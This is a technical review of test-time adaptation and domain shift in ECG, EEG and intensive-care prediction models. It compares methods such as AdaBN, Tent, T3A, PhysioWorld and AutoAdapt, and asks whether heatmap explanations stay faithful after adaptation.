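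To check the argument about pathways, Kim measured whether *A* moved each prototype towards the patient's own beats of that class. In chest-patch recordings, it moved the supraventricular prototype closer in 85% of cases and would have moved the ventricular prototype further away in 75%. In three older databases, it would have moved the ventricular prototype further away in 93% to 100% of cases. Atrial premature beats that take an abnormal route through the ventricles are a sharper test, because they start where other supraventricular beats do but travel differently. The correction moved the prototype away from these beats in 83% to 100% of cases, as expected if the argument is right, although only two recordings contained enough of them to count.

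### A locked test on chest-patch recordings

Kim finalized the model, its settings and the statistical tests, then ran the main comparison once on Icentia11k, a database of single-channel chest-patch recordings. The test covered 493 patients and 3.6 million beats, of which 98.6% were normal, 0.8% ventricular and 0.6% supraventricular. The main score, arrhythmia macro-F1, is the average of the F1 scores for supraventricular and ventricular beats.

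| Method | Arrhythmia macro-F1 (%) | Ventricular beats found (%) | Supraventricular beats found (%) | False ventricular alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.5 | 75.5 | 61.0 | 41.1 |
| AdaBN | 24.7 | 92.0 | 34.1 | 146.3 |
| Tent | 28.3 | 91.7 | 38.0 | 137.0 |
| T3A | 25.6 | 77.5 | 46.2 | 48.6 |
| Riemannian re-centring | 42.8 | 74.5 | 56.7 | 21.4 |
| Move the normal prototype only | 35.2 | 69.9 | 18.4 | 11.0 |
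| Move all four prototypes | 44.7 | 72.7 | 61.1 | 17.6 |
| Move all except ventricular | 34.9 | 74.8 | 66.9 | 63.4 |
| Move normal and supraventricular | 48.7 | 73.5 | 66.9 | 13.2 |

AdaBN detected more ventricular beats than any other version, but only 14.4% of the beats it classified as ventricular were ventricular. It misclassified 4.3% of normal beats as ventricular, up from 1.2% without adaptation. There were 131 normal beats for every ventricular one, so this produced more than five false alarms for each real ventricular beat. AdaBN also classified 47% of the supraventricular beats as ventricular.

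Balanced accuracy over the three classes fell only from 69.9% to 64.3%, which hides most of this damage. A cardiologist reading the output would have seen ventricular beats making up 5.4% of the average recording, when the true figure was 0.9%.

T3A failed for a different reason. It rebuilds a class's prototype from the beats the model assigns to that class, and leaves the prototype unchanged only if there are none. In four out of five recordings, the first five minutes contained no supraventricular beats, so any beats T3A used to rebuild that prototype belonged to other classes. Only 5.6% of the beats it labeled supraventricular were labeled correctly.

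The last four rows of the table show that the score depends heavily on which prototypes move. When only the normal prototype moved, the model misclassified 72% of supraventricular beats as normal. Moving all four raised the score by 10 points over no adaptation, so most of the 14-point gain does not depend on choosing prototypes by the pathway argument. Holding the ventricular prototype still, as that argument recommends, lowered the score to 34.9%. The score rose to 48.7% only when the fusion prototype was also held still.

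This has little to do with real fusion beats, because none of the test beats had that label. Some normal beats lie between the adapted normal prototype and the fixed ventricular one, and the model matches them to the fixed fusion prototype instead of raising a ventricular alarm. The model classified 4.4% of normal beats as fusion, which did not lower the main score. When Kim prevented the model from choosing fusion at all, the score was 34.0%, no better than without adaptation. A monitor using this method would have to treat "fusion" as "no alarm", and would then miss the 3.5% of ventricular beats that the model classifies as fusion.

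Kim calculated the alarm rates from the saved predictions after the locked test. The rates pool all recordings, and a minority of recordings with very many false alarms dominates them. In the median recording, Kim's method reduced false ventricular alarms only from 1.5 to 1.2 an hour, whereas AdaBN raised them to 23.9. With supraventricular alarms included, Kim's method still produced 59 false alarms an hour over the whole test.

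Kim, the study's only author, is head of AI at HUINNO, an ECG company, but tested none of its products in the study. Kim also wrote the versions of Tent and T3A that the new method beat. The locked test does guard against selective reporting, and Kim describes the earlier failures, including a version with no clear benefit on the INCART database. The test took each beat's position from the database's annotations, which is a bigger practical worry. With an off-the-shelf beat detector that Kim had not tuned for chest patches, the gain shrank from 14.1 points to 3.8, and ordinary re-centring scored slightly higher than the new method (26.8% against 26.1%).

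### How much of the damage comes from class proportions

Kim trained the network on equal numbers of the four classes, but AdaBN then refits the network's batch-normalization statistics to recordings in which nearly every beat is normal. This refitting should shift normal beats towards the other classes, as matching the means did in the heartbeat example.

To test this explanation, Kim gave AdaBN the true labels for the first five minutes and weighted the beats so that every class present counted equally. The test used MIT-BIH and INCART recordings that had more than one class in those minutes.

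| Test set, with training data in brackets | No adaptation (%) | AdaBN (%) | AdaBN, classes weighted equally (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-BIH (14 patients) | 45.0 | 40.3 | 42.1 |
| MIT-BIH (DS1) | 41.7 | 34.9 | 38.7 |
| INCART (all of MIT-BIH) | 69.2 | 67.4 | 68.2 |
| INCART (DS1) | 63.8 | 51.8 | 57.4 |

The weighting recovered 37% to 56% of the loss in arrhythmia macro-F1, but AdaBN still did worse than no adaptation in all four tests. So unequal proportions seem to explain roughly half of the loss. The rest may come from applying one correction to beats that need different ones, which is Kim's view. It could also come from noisy estimates, since five minutes may contain only a handful of rare beats.

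The chest-patch results also suggest that imbalance is only part of the problem. AdaBN lowered the score by 10.2 points in recordings where fewer than 80% of the early beats were normal, but by only 3.8 points where at least 99% were. However, the second group scored only 10.8% before adaptation, so its score had less room to fall.

If only the class proportions differ, the features need no adjustment. A standard correction, which Kim calls Prior-EM, estimates the proportions from the model's predictions and rescales its probabilities to match. On INCART, Prior-EM beat Kim's method by 76.0% to 72.7% with one set of training data and by 75.6% to 69.1% with the other. The gain came from supraventricular beats, whose F1 score rose from 50% to 68% in the first comparison, while the score for ventricular beats fell slightly. INCART has only 32 patients, so a lead of a few points is weak evidence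 that one method is better.

On the chest patch, the same correction scored 29.6%, below the unadapted model. In 87% of cases, it estimated the share of supraventricular beats at less than one in a million, and it did this even in two-thirds of the cases where the first five minutes contained such beats. Once the estimate is that low, the model has almost no chance of detecting a supraventricular beat later in the recording.

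### Twelve-lead diagnosis in three countries

AdaBN can do as much harm on ordinary 12-lead ECGs. In *Test-Time Adaptation for ECG Classification*, Jiang, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a network on German recordings to recognise normal rhythm and five abnormalities, including atrial fibrillation and both kinds of bundle branch block, then applied it to Chinese and American recordings. They compared existing methods with their own, BeatRhythm-TTA, in three modes of use. The figures are macro-F1 scores in per cent, averaged over the two target countries.

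| Method | All recordings at once | One at a time, keeping changes | One at a time, resetting after each |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 60.6 | 60.6 | 60.6 |
| AdaBN | 49.5 | 60.4 | 59.1 |
| Tent | 60.5 | 54.9 | 60.1 |
| BeatRhythm-TTA | 62.4 | 61.7 | 62.6 |

How a method was applied mattered as much as which method was chosen. AdaBN lost 11 points when it took its statistics from the whole target set, but almost nothing when it processed recordings one at a time and kept its changes from one recording to the next. Tent showed the opposite pattern. A method could therefore pass an offline trial and then fail at the bedside.

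AdaBN's average AUROC fell from 88.1% to 85.3%, a much smaller drop than in its macro-F1, so much of the macro-F1 loss probably came from scores shifting across a fixed decision threshold. The ranking also got somewhat worse, which changing the threshold would not fix.

BeatRhythm-TTA scores only one to two points higher than no adaptation, and Jiang and colleagues give no confidence intervals. The scores are averages over the six classes, so they do not show whether performance improved on the rarer diagnoses.

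The method trains on its own predictions only when their confidence is high and the signal looks clean. The signal-quality score is higher for short, sharp QRS complexes, so a strict threshold would tend to exclude patients with bundle branch block, whose QRS complexes are wide. The threshold of 0.05 is probably too low to exclude them. If the three parts of the score are the plain ratios the paper describes, the score cannot fall below about 0.067, so every recording with detectable beats would pass.

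### Online adaptation when one class is rare

Kim's method relies on the most common class, which is nearly always available. The task is harder for the online version of *SPDIM* that Chu and colleagues built for EEG, because its loss favors predictions spread across the classes. If there is one rare trial for every ten common ones, the 32 trials in its memory include about three rare ones on average, and none about one time in twenty.

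The correction worked better than this suggests. In a simulation at the same ratio, ordinary re-centring moved the common class away from the same class in the source data, while the online correction nearly realigned both classes. In recordings of imagined movements from nine people, balanced accuracy peaked at about 66% with a learning rate of 0.005, and only rates from about 0.003 to 0.03 were useful. Chu and colleagues needed labels to find that range, so someone without labels would have to guess it.

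These experiments are a limited test of what happens to rare events. Chu and colleagues created the imbalance by discarding trials from one class, which at the most extreme ratio left about 14 rare trials per person in one dataset and 20 in the other. A single trial then changes that class's sensitivity by 5 to 7 points, though averaging over ten random selections reduces the noise. They also report balanced accuracy, which does not show what share of the rare-class predictions were right, the measure that revealed AdaBN's problem in the heartbeat test.

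### Measurement habits in intensive care

In intensive care, the clinical context includes staff decisions, such as what to measure and how often. Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, studied whether what a model learns from these decisions at one hospital still applies at another. Pike trained models on the first 48 hours of each stay to predict death in hospital, using 7,762 patients at the Boston hospital behind the MIMIC databases. Pike then tested the models on 21,682 later patients at the same hospital and 43,878 patients at 204 eICU hospitals.

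| Information given to the model | AUROC, Boston | AUROC, eICU |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly the latest values | 0.849 | 0.790 |
| Plus severity, trends and variability over the 48 hours | 0.870 | 0.819 |
| Plus timing and frequency of measurements | 0.876 | 0.818 |

The patient's course over time was useful everywhere. Measurement habits helped a little in Boston and not at all in eICU. When every eICU hospital counted equally regardless of size, adding measurement habits made the predicted probabilities slightly but significantly worse.

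Training on eICU gave the opposite result. Measurement habits then improved predictions both in Boston and at eICU hospitals that Pike had left out of training. They still helped in Boston after Pike cut the training set to 7,762 patients, so the number of patients does not explain the difference. Adding more Boston patients to the original training set brought no clear benefit in eICU either. The difference probably arises because a model trained at many hospitals can learn which habits signal a sick patient everywhere and which are local routine.

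Pike did not test feature alignment, but the results suggest that alignment could discard information that helps a model trained at many hospitals. Alignment is meant to remove any difference in measurement habits between two hospitals, which might do little harm to a model trained at only one.

Pike also tested the models on eICU records with some measurements deleted. The deletions removed the advantage of including measurement habits, but retraining on records with the same kind of deletions restored it. The records still contained the information, but its meaning had changed, and the model needed labelled examples to learn the new meaning.

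### Treatment habits in intensive care

Treatment is harder to handle than measurement because it changes the signals that prompted it. Doctors give vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, to patients whose pressure is falling. High doses therefore coincide with low pressure in the records, and a model can wrongly learn that the drug lowers blood pressure.

In *Sign-Constrained Intervention Effects for Domain-Generalizable ICU World Models*, Xu, Konz and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict a patient's next vital signs from earlier vital signs and drug doses. To create a shift in treatment habits, they trained on patients in either the lowest or the highest quarter of drug use and tested on the opposite quarter. The table gives the average error over nine vital signs, in their physical units.

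| Method | No shift | Shift in vasopressor use | Shift in sedative use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last measurement | 10.57 | 10.83 | 10.91 |
| Network without alignment | 7.95 | 11.15 | 11.60 |
| CORAL | 10.21 | 11.20 | 10.95 |
| PhysioWorld | 7.95 | 9.42 | 9.21 |

With a shift in drug use, the ordinary network was less accurate than repeating the last measurement. Differences in age, disease or year of treatment reduced accuracy less, with errors between 9.3 and 10.7.

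CORAL, which aligned features across groups of training patients, did not solve the problem. When Xu and colleagues set the doses to zero, its predictions changed by an average of 0.22, compared with 1.08 for the network without alignment, so they barely depended on treatment. They also varied less than half as much between patients as the real values did, because they had moved towards the average patient. Some of this may be due to a different network, since the paper does not list CORAL among the methods that share one.

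However, CORAL lost little of value. When the doses changed, the unaligned network moved its predictions in the pharmacologically correct direction only 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The network aligned with CORAL did so 51% of the time. Alignment seems to have suppressed a misleading association without replacing it with a correct one.

PhysioWorld, proposed by Xu and colleagues, takes the direction of each treatment effect from pharmacology and its size from the data. It runs the network once with the recorded doses and once with the doses set to zero, and uses the difference as the effect. If that effect contradicts one of 70 rules covering 28 drugs, such as "this drug raises blood pressure", the method removes the contradiction. With this correction, the predictions moved in the right direction 86% of the time. Much of the benefit comes from the rules themselves, because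 applying them only to the final prediction already reduced the errors to 9.65 and 9.38.

Xu and colleagues also tried learning the rules from the patient records instead of taking them from pharmacology. The learned directions were right for only 48% of drug and vital-sign pairs, and almost all of the improvement disappeared.

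## Whether a model's explanations hold after adaptation

Clinicians who doubt a prediction may want to know which part of the signal it depends on. Oh and Bui write that adversarial networks and hierarchical feature alignment often fail to address the need for "preserving medical context and interpretability". The heartbeat and intensive-care experiments above give some support to the claim about medical context, though mostly for other methods. Oh and Bui offer no evidence for the claim about interpretability, which they make in their review of earlier work without citing a source. Their main experiments measure accuracy, precision, recall and F1, and none of the 11 methods they compare with their own is adversarial. The claim about interpretability is therefore a hypothesis, and testing it requires a way to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

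### How researchers explain a prediction

Most explanations score each measurement at each moment, often as a heatmap over the signal. The simplest score is the gradient, which is how much the prediction changes when the measurement changes slightly. It can miss important measurements. Suppose a model's predicted risk rises by 10 percentage points for each mmol/L of lactate between 1 and 5, then stays flat. For a patient with a lactate of 7, the gradient is zero, although lactate has added 40 points to the risk.

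Integrated gradients solve this by averaging the gradient along a path from a reference record $x^0$, such as normal values, to the patient's record *x*:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i^0)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x^0 + \alpha(x - x^0)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

As lactate rises from 1 to 7, the gradient is 10 for the first two-thirds of the range and zero for the rest. The average gradient is about 6.7, and multiplying it by the 6-point change in lactate gives the right answer, 40.

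Occlusion hides part of the record and measures how much the prediction changes. But an ECG with a blank stretch is unlike anything in the training data, so the unfamiliar input may cause some of the change. Attention-based methods use the weights a network applies when it combines information from different moments. Learned-mask methods search for the smallest part of the record that still gives nearly the same prediction, and can penalise masks that change abruptly over time.

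An explanation is faithful if the measurements it highlights are the ones the prediction depends on. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, use two measures of this. Suppose a network gives a patient an 80% risk of death. If removing the highlighted measurements lowers the risk to 30%, comprehensiveness is 0.5. If removing all the other measurements lowers it only to 75%, sufficiency is 0.05. A faithful explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, and the combined score is

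$$\text{comprehensiveness} \times (1 - \text{sufficiency}) = 0.475$$

Faithfulness is different from medical plausibility. If a network detects heart attacks from interference on the recording, a faithful heatmap highlights the interference.

### Unreliable explanations without any adaptation

Fan and colleagues tested six explanation methods on three networks and three tasks from MIMIC-IV: predicting death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes). They explained the predictions for about 1,000 randomly chosen samples and compared each method with a baseline that highlights measurements at random. The Chefer method requires an attention mechanism, which only two of the networks have.

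| Method | How it scores a measurement | Network and task pairs in which it beat random highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| Chefer | Attention weights combined with gradients | 6 of 6 |
| Integrated gradients | Average gradient on the way from a reference record | 9 of 9 |
| SHAP | Average effect over many combinations of measurements | 9 of 9 |
| GIM | Gradients adjusted for the way attention compensates for changes | 7 of 9 |
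| DeepLIFT | Differences from a reference, traced back layer by layer | 6 of 9 |
| LIME | A simple linear model fitted to altered copies of the record | 6 of 9 |

DeepLIFT did worse than random highlighting three times, all on networks with attention. Even one such result is a bad sign for a method meant to justify medical decisions. SHAP was more dependable but slow, and explaining all 137,778 predictions of death would have taken an estimated 300 hours. Chefer outperformed integrated gradients in four of six pairs and ran about 15 times faster. Adding attention to the recurrent network reduced its accuracy only slightly, so a developer could choose a network partly because it is easier to explain.

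In *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, Yadav and Subbian (2025) studied a network that used 231 variables to predict, every five minutes throughout a patient's stay, whether circulatory failure would begin within 12 hours. They applied 14 explanation methods to two patients and judged the heatmaps by eye.

Heatmaps from gradient, SHAP and occlusion methods changed sharply between consecutive predictions, five minutes apart. Gradient and SHAP methods gave nearly all the importance to the current moment, so their maps showed little of what led up to the failure. Some occlusion methods gave importance to measurements taken after the prediction, which can't be right because the network had no access to them. Learned masks gave smoother maps, with scores that rose as the failure approached, and Yadav and Subbian recommend them for this reason.

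Their evidence for masks is weak, though. The search for a mask can reward smoothness directly, so a smooth map doesn't show that the mask is faithful, and they did not measure faithfulness. A patient's condition may barely change in five minutes while what the network relies on changes a lot, in which case a faithful map should change too. They also compared moments during circulatory failure, when the task requires no prediction, so the network may have behaved less predictably than it would in use.

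ECG heatmaps have similar problems. According to Bhardwaj, Vasudev and Jayaraman (2026), in *From signal to bedside*, Arends and colleagues tested 12 methods on more than 1.5 million maps and found limited reliability. They checked, among other things, whether different methods agree and whether a map depends on what the network has learned. *Signal or noise?* explains that the second check matters because, in image recognition, some methods give almost the same heatmap after researchers replace the network's weights with random numbers.

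*IECG* (2026) compared heatmaps with the true locations of abnormalities on the ECG. Three foundation models scored between 50% and 61% on a localisation AUROC, where chance is 50%. The *IECG* models, which have explanations built into their design, did clearly better. A low score could mean that the heatmaps are unfaithful, or that they faithfully show a model relying on something other than the abnormality.

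For EEG, the older study *Towards best practice of interpreting deep learning models* found that three of seven explanation methods failed to beat random maps in most conditions. DeepLIFT was among the four that did better, unlike in intensive care, so a method's performance on one kind of network does not reliably predict its performance on another. *EEG-Xplain* (2026) likewise found no single best method across EEG foundation models.

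### How adaptation could change an explanation

Alignment can break the link between a model's features and named measurements. In the earlier re-centring example, the first channel after re-centring is electrode 1 divided by 2 for patient A, and 1.5 times electrode 1 minus 0.5 times electrode 2 for patient B. A classifier that puts a large weight on "channel 1" is using different combinations of electrodes in the two patients. Because the re-centring matrix is known, we can trace the weight back to the electrodes. A neural network trained with an alignment loss has no such matrix, and the loss doesn't require its features to be meaningful to a doctor. Heatmaps over the original signal are still possible because gradients pass through the whole network, but it is harder to tell what any internal feature represents.

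Test-time adaptation also changes the model between patients or hospitals. In the earlier example, where an amplifier doubles every value, AdaBN's correction also halves the gradient. A plain gradient map would fade by half, although the model processes the recording exactly as before. Integrated gradients would stay the same if the reference record doubled too, because the difference between the recording and the reference would also double, offsetting the smaller gradient. A changed heatmap can also reflect an improvement, for instance if the model has stopped relying on interference.

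Tent's changes build up from patient to patient, while AdaTTT's disappear after each prediction. To investigate a mistake later, a hospital would therefore have to save the adapted weights, or the explanation, with every prediction.

### Adapted models that remain readable

*SPDAlign* is the best example of a model that remains interpretable after alignment. Li and colleagues built it from linear filters, re-centring, a rotation for each person and a linear classifier. The model is linear after it takes the logarithm of the covariance matrices, so they can trace the classifier's weights back to patterns on the scalp.

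The weights alone would be misleading. Suppose electrode 1 records a brain signal plus interference, and electrode 2 records only the interference. The best classifier subtracts one from the other, with weights of 1 and −1, which wrongly suggests that there is relevant brain activity under electrode 2. If the signal and the interference each have a variance of 1, multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix gives the correct pattern:

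$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

*SPDAlign* applies a version of this idea to covariance matrices. In a test on mental workload, the most informative activity was in the theta band (roughly 4 to 8 Hz), over the frontal and parietal regions of the head. Earlier neuroscience studies link both to workload.

Li and colleagues tested the model on people it had not trained on. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent. For the last column, they used each new person's labels to find the rotation.

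| Task | Best other method | *SPDAlign* | *SPDAlign*, rotation found with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined movement | 73.9 | 72.7 | 92.6 |
| Workload | 56.5 | 57.6 | 88.3 |
| Mental stress | 82.4 | 84.5 | 95.8 |
| Driving fatigue | 78.4 | 82.7 | 94.8 |

*SPDAlign* was competitive on all four tasks, so its linear structure did not reduce accuracy much. However, none of the tasks is a medical diagnosis, and the paper shows scalp patterns only for workload. It also does not test whether the patterns are faithful or compare them with the patterns before alignment. The patterns are plausible because they agree with earlier neuroscience, and the linear structure is a good reason to expect them to be faithful.

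Using labels raised the workload score by 31 points (last column), so the rotation that *SPDAlign* finds without them is probably often wrong, although some of the gain could come from fitting noise in the labels. A wrong rotation makes one pattern of brain activity look like another, so an explanation that is right for the group could be wrong for an individual patient.

*Exploring Accurate and Transparent Domain Adaptation in Predictive Healthcare* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a second counterexample, this one involving diagnosis. Its model, ExtraCare, uses the diagnosis codes in health records. It aligns source and target features with MMD but keeps a separate part for whatever distinguishes the two groups of patients. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites features as a list in which most entries are zero, makes the features readable. Hu and colleagues switch off one entry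 at a time and see which predicted diagnoses change. One entry, for example, mainly affected predictions of anxiety and depression. They also check whether each entry helps to tell source patients from target patients, which shows a clinician what varies between the two groups.

This did not reduce accuracy. When the model moved between eICU hospitals in different regions, its AUROC for heart failure was 0.919, compared with 0.845 without adaptation and 0.872 with alignment alone. The evidence for the explanations is weaker. Two people with medical training preferred them to those of an ordinary sparse autoencoder in 64% of judgments, but they assessed only 25 patients, so the preference could be due to chance. Diagnosis codes also already have names, unlike the samples of an ECG.

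Parameters that differ between patients can also be readable. *Personalized Convolutional Dictionary Learning of Physiological Time Series* (Roques, Gruffaz et al., 2025) describes each person's signal as a set of shared waveform shapes, such as one step of a walk, stretched or compressed in time by a few personal parameters. A clinician could see directly how a patient differs from the common shape. Making diagnoses from these descriptions would require adding a classifier.

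### Comparing explanations before and after adaptation

No published study appears to have compared the explanations of an ECG, EEG or intensive-care model before and after adaptation. Researchers usually show explanations only for the adapted model. For example, *Brain foundation model-guided source-selective domain adaptation for cross-subject EEG decoding* (2025) compares one person's heatmaps after adaptation with a map of the raw EEG, and concludes that adaptation preserved the relevant brain activity. It doesn't show the unadapted model's heatmaps, which might have been the same or better.

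The closest direct test uses microscope images of tissue. In *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology*, Bahumanya, Harshith and colleagues (2026) ran 16 adaptation methods on five networks and compared heatmaps of the same image before and after adaptation. Their index averages six measures of agreement, and a value of 1 means the heatmap did not change. BN-Adapt is a form of AdaBN. The AUROC column is an average over all five networks.

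| Method | Change in AUROC | Index, ResNet-50 | Index, EfficientNet-B3 | Index, three transformer networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BN-Adapt | −0.016 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Tent | +0.001 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| T3A | −0.134 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Tent drastically changed the heatmaps of one convolutional network while hardly changing its average AUROC, so a hospital that monitored only accuracy would have missed the change. The transformers' heatmaps barely changed, but Bahumanya and colleagues had frozen most of those networks, so little in them could change. The index also measures only how much a heatmap changed, so it can't show whether the new one is less faithful.

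T3A's perfect index is worrying. T3A changes the templates that decide the class, and AUROC fell by 0.134, so heatmaps of the adapted predictions should have changed at least a little. The heatmaps probably describe the network without its new templates, in which case they don't explain the adapted predictions. Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz report that clinicians use ECG heatmaps mostly for reassurance, so a heatmap that stays the same while the model gets worse would falsely reassure them.

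Retraining can make old explanations out of date. Ozechi (2026) studied a detector of fraudulent payments in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* Replacing the five features ranked highest in the old model's explanation changed the retrained model's score 72% to 77% as much as replacing the top five from the retrained model's own explanation. This result comes from one dataset outside medicine, but it is a reason to produce new explanations after every update.

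An experiment on ECGs could test the claim about interpretability directly:

1. Train a network on one hospital's recordings and adapt it to a second hospital, once with adversarial alignment and once with the weight of the alignment loss set to zero. Adapt further copies with AdaBN, Tent and T3A.
2. Keep only the explanation methods that beat random highlighting on the unadapted network.
3. Ask cardiologists to mark the parts of each test recording that support the diagnosis, without seeing any heatmaps.
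4. Explain every test recording with each version of the network, and measure how faithful each heatmap is to the version that produced it and how well it matches the cardiologists' marks.

Two networks that differ only in their random starting weights can also give different heatmaps, so the researchers would need to measure that variation first. They should report results for rare diagnoses separately and group recordings by whether the predicted diagnosis changed. Oh and Bui would be right about interpretability if alignment made heatmaps less faithful, or moved them away from the cardiologists' marks on recordings that the network still diagnosed correctly.

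## Labelled local patients and broad pretraining as alternatives

Labels are expensive, but many hospitals could afford to label data from a few dozen of their own patients. A hospital could also start from a model pretrained on enough recordings that it needs less adapting. Both options avoid the assumptions behind alignment without labels, but they also have drawbacks.

### Classifiers trained for one patient

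Researchers used local labels in heart monitoring long before today's adaptation methods. Hu, Palreddy and Tompkins (1997), in *A Patient-Adaptable ECG Beat Classifier Using a Mixture of Experts Approach*, trained a small classifier on a short stretch of one patient's ECG and combined it with a global classifier trained on many patients. In *A patient adapting heartbeat classifier using ECG morphology and heart-beat interval features*, a global classifier first labelled the recording, an expert checked and corrected some beats, and a local classifier learned from the corrections. Performance improved with more local training. Kiranyaz, İnce and Gabbouj (2016) trained a separate small convolutional network for each patient. According to Kiranyaz (2019), each network learned from the labelled beats in the first five minutes of the patient's recording and a set of 200 beats shared across all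 patients.

The common beats, which come from other people, matter because the first five minutes of a patient's recording may contain no supraventricular beats, as in most of Kim's chest-patch recordings. The network then has to learn what supraventricular beats look like from the common beats. An expert also has to label beats for every new patient, which is reasonable for a recording that lasts for days but not for a ten-second ECG.

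### AutoAdapt: choosing how to adapt from a few patients

For an outcome such as death, each patient supplies only one label, and it comes too late to help that patient. The hospital therefore has to learn from earlier patients, and may have only a few who had the outcome. In *AutoAdapt*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) built a system that selects how to use those few cases.

AutoAdapt chooses among complete recipes, each specifying which pretrained network to use, how much of it to retrain, how to sample and weight the local patients, and whether to use waveforms, health records or both. Retraining can update anything from none of the parameters to all 26.8 million involved in the prediction. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), an intermediate option, freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, which here have 197,121 parameters.

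The system works as follows:

1. It fits each recipe on some of the labelled local patients and tests it on the others, rotating until every patient has a prediction from a model that did not train on them.
2. It adds two clues that need no outcome labels: how closely the network's original task resembles the new one, and how easily a classifier can tell source patients from target patients.
3. It turns this evidence into a set of weights $\tilde{w}$ for combining the recipes' predictions.
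4. It mixes these weights with $w_0$, which puts all the weight on a default recipe chosen in advance:

$$w = \rho\,\tilde{w} + (1-\rho)\,w_0$$

The reliability ρ is between 0 and 1. It depends on how many labelled patients had the outcome, how often the combination beats the default when patients are resampled at random, and whether it still beats the default after any one patient with the outcome is removed. Suppose the default predicts a 20% risk for a patient and the combination predicts 60%. The final prediction is 30% if ρ = 0.25, and stays at the default's 20% if ρ = 0.

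Wang and colleagues pretrained their networks on MIMIC-III waveforms and adapted them to MIMIC-IV and to ALOTT, a database from another intensive-care unit. The table shows AUROC averaged over six tasks in each database.

| Method | How it uses the local patients | ALOTT, 32 positive and 32 negative patients per task | MIMIC-IV, 1 to 6 positive patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen network | Trains only a new classifier | 0.548 | 0.567 |
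| Full fine-tuning | Retrains the whole network | 0.655 | 0.560 |
| PRAM | Looks up similar labelled patients | 0.516 | 0.585 |
| AdaMerging | Weights models by minimising entropy, without labels | 0.608 | 0.553 |
| LoraHub | Weights models using labels | 0.656 | 0.561 |
| AutoAdapt | Weights recipes using labels, with a fallback | 0.701 | 0.877 |

On ALOTT, LoraHub beat AdaMerging by 0.048, which suggests that labels help choose between models. With one to six positive patients, the advantage shrank to 0.008. AutoAdapt's fallback is meant for this situation.

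AutoAdapt's gain on ALOTT is believable. It scored highest on five of the six tasks and averaged 0.686 across all 20 ALOTT tasks, against 0.652 for the previous best. But Wang and colleagues developed the method on this database, which probably inflates its scores, and they give no confidence intervals. A hospital would also struggle to confirm the gain on its own patients, because with 32 positive and 32 negative patients, an AUROC of 0.7 has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.13.

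The MIMIC-IV result is much harder to believe. For acute kidney injury, AutoAdapt learned from nine or ten patients and scored 0.904, while nine other methods scored between 0.405 and 0.508. Combining models that rank patients no better than chance would not normally produce one that ranks them this well. For death, each training set had only one or two positive patients. The published thresholds require at least four before the system departs from a ready-made classifier, so it should have kept that classifier. It still scored 0.847, while the best other method scored 0.685. In the paper's analysis of choosing between source networks, the best average was 0.646. MIMIC-IV was also a development dataset, and it comes from the same hospital as MIMIC-III, so it doesn't test transfer to a new hospital. The result needs to be reproduced before anyone relies on it.

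Another ALOTT experiment better shows how many patients the method needs. Wang and colleagues predicted new vasopressor use from one to 32 positive patients and an equal number of negative ones. With one positive patient, the system always kept its default. With four or more, it beat two fixed recipes, and with 32 its AUROC was 0.747. The recipe it chose still varied with the sample of patients.

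The sample of 64 patients is half positive, so if 5% of patients have the outcome, a hospital would have to go through about 640 records to find the 32 positive cases. A balanced sample also distorts predicted probabilities. If a model calibrated on it gives a patient a 50% risk, that risk should be about 5% on a ward where 5% of patients have the outcome. The hospital can correct the predictions if it knows the true rate.

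### ADAPTOOD: retraining according to the size of the shift

Vavaroutas and colleagues decide how much of an ECG network to retrain from the distance between source and target signals. They reduce the signals to a single component and calculate two distances. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the target is from the centre of the source data, relative to its spread, and the Hellinger distance measures how little the two distributions overlap. They divide each by 10 and average them to get *D*, a measure of shift that they call uncertainty. Of the network's *L* layers, the number they retrain is

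$$\frac{L}{2}\Bigl[(1-D) + e^{-\alpha D}\Bigr]$$

With ten layers and α = 1, this means retraining about eight layers when *D* is 0.2 and three when it is 0.8. Under the formula, then, less of the network is retrained when the shift is larger, although the paper's text describes the opposite. Either rule is defensible, because a large shift calls for more change, but more change means more overfitting when there are few labels. The Hellinger distance probably has little influence, since under its usual definition it cannot exceed 1 and so adds at most 0.05 to *D*.

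The network first learned to detect atrial fibrillation. After fine-tuning on 1,000 labelled heartbeats from the MIT-BIH database, it found 82.0% of abnormal beats, compared with 74.0% for the best other method and 49.9% for the same network trained from scratch. On a second ECG database its accuracy was 92.2%, compared with 87.5% for the best other method.

Vavaroutas and colleagues drew the 1,000 beats at random and do not report a patient-disjoint split, so many of the test beats may come from patients who also supplied training beats. If so, the result is closer to a patient-specific classifier's performance than to performance on new patients. It is also unclear whether measuring the shift helped, because no experiment fixed the number of layers while keeping everything else the same. On the second database, the method led by 4.7 points, of which 4.0 came from automatic tuning of the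 optimiser and learning rate.

### Oh and Bui's multi-view pretraining

The method that Oh and Bui propose as an answer to domain shift also needs target labels. It first learns from unlabelled source recordings, using three views of each one: the raw signal, its slope and its frequency content. The slope at time *t* is

$$\dot{x}_t = \frac{3x_t - 4x_{t-1} + x_{t-2}}{2\,\Delta t}$$

The coefficients sum to zero, so a constant offset in the recording disappears from this view. Each view has its own network and a contrastive loss like CLUDA's, which here compares each recording with an altered copy of itself. An attention layer passes information between the three views. Oh and Bui then fine-tune the whole model on labelled target data.

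They pretrained the model on sleep EEG and fine-tuned it separately for four tasks. The scores are F1 in per cent.

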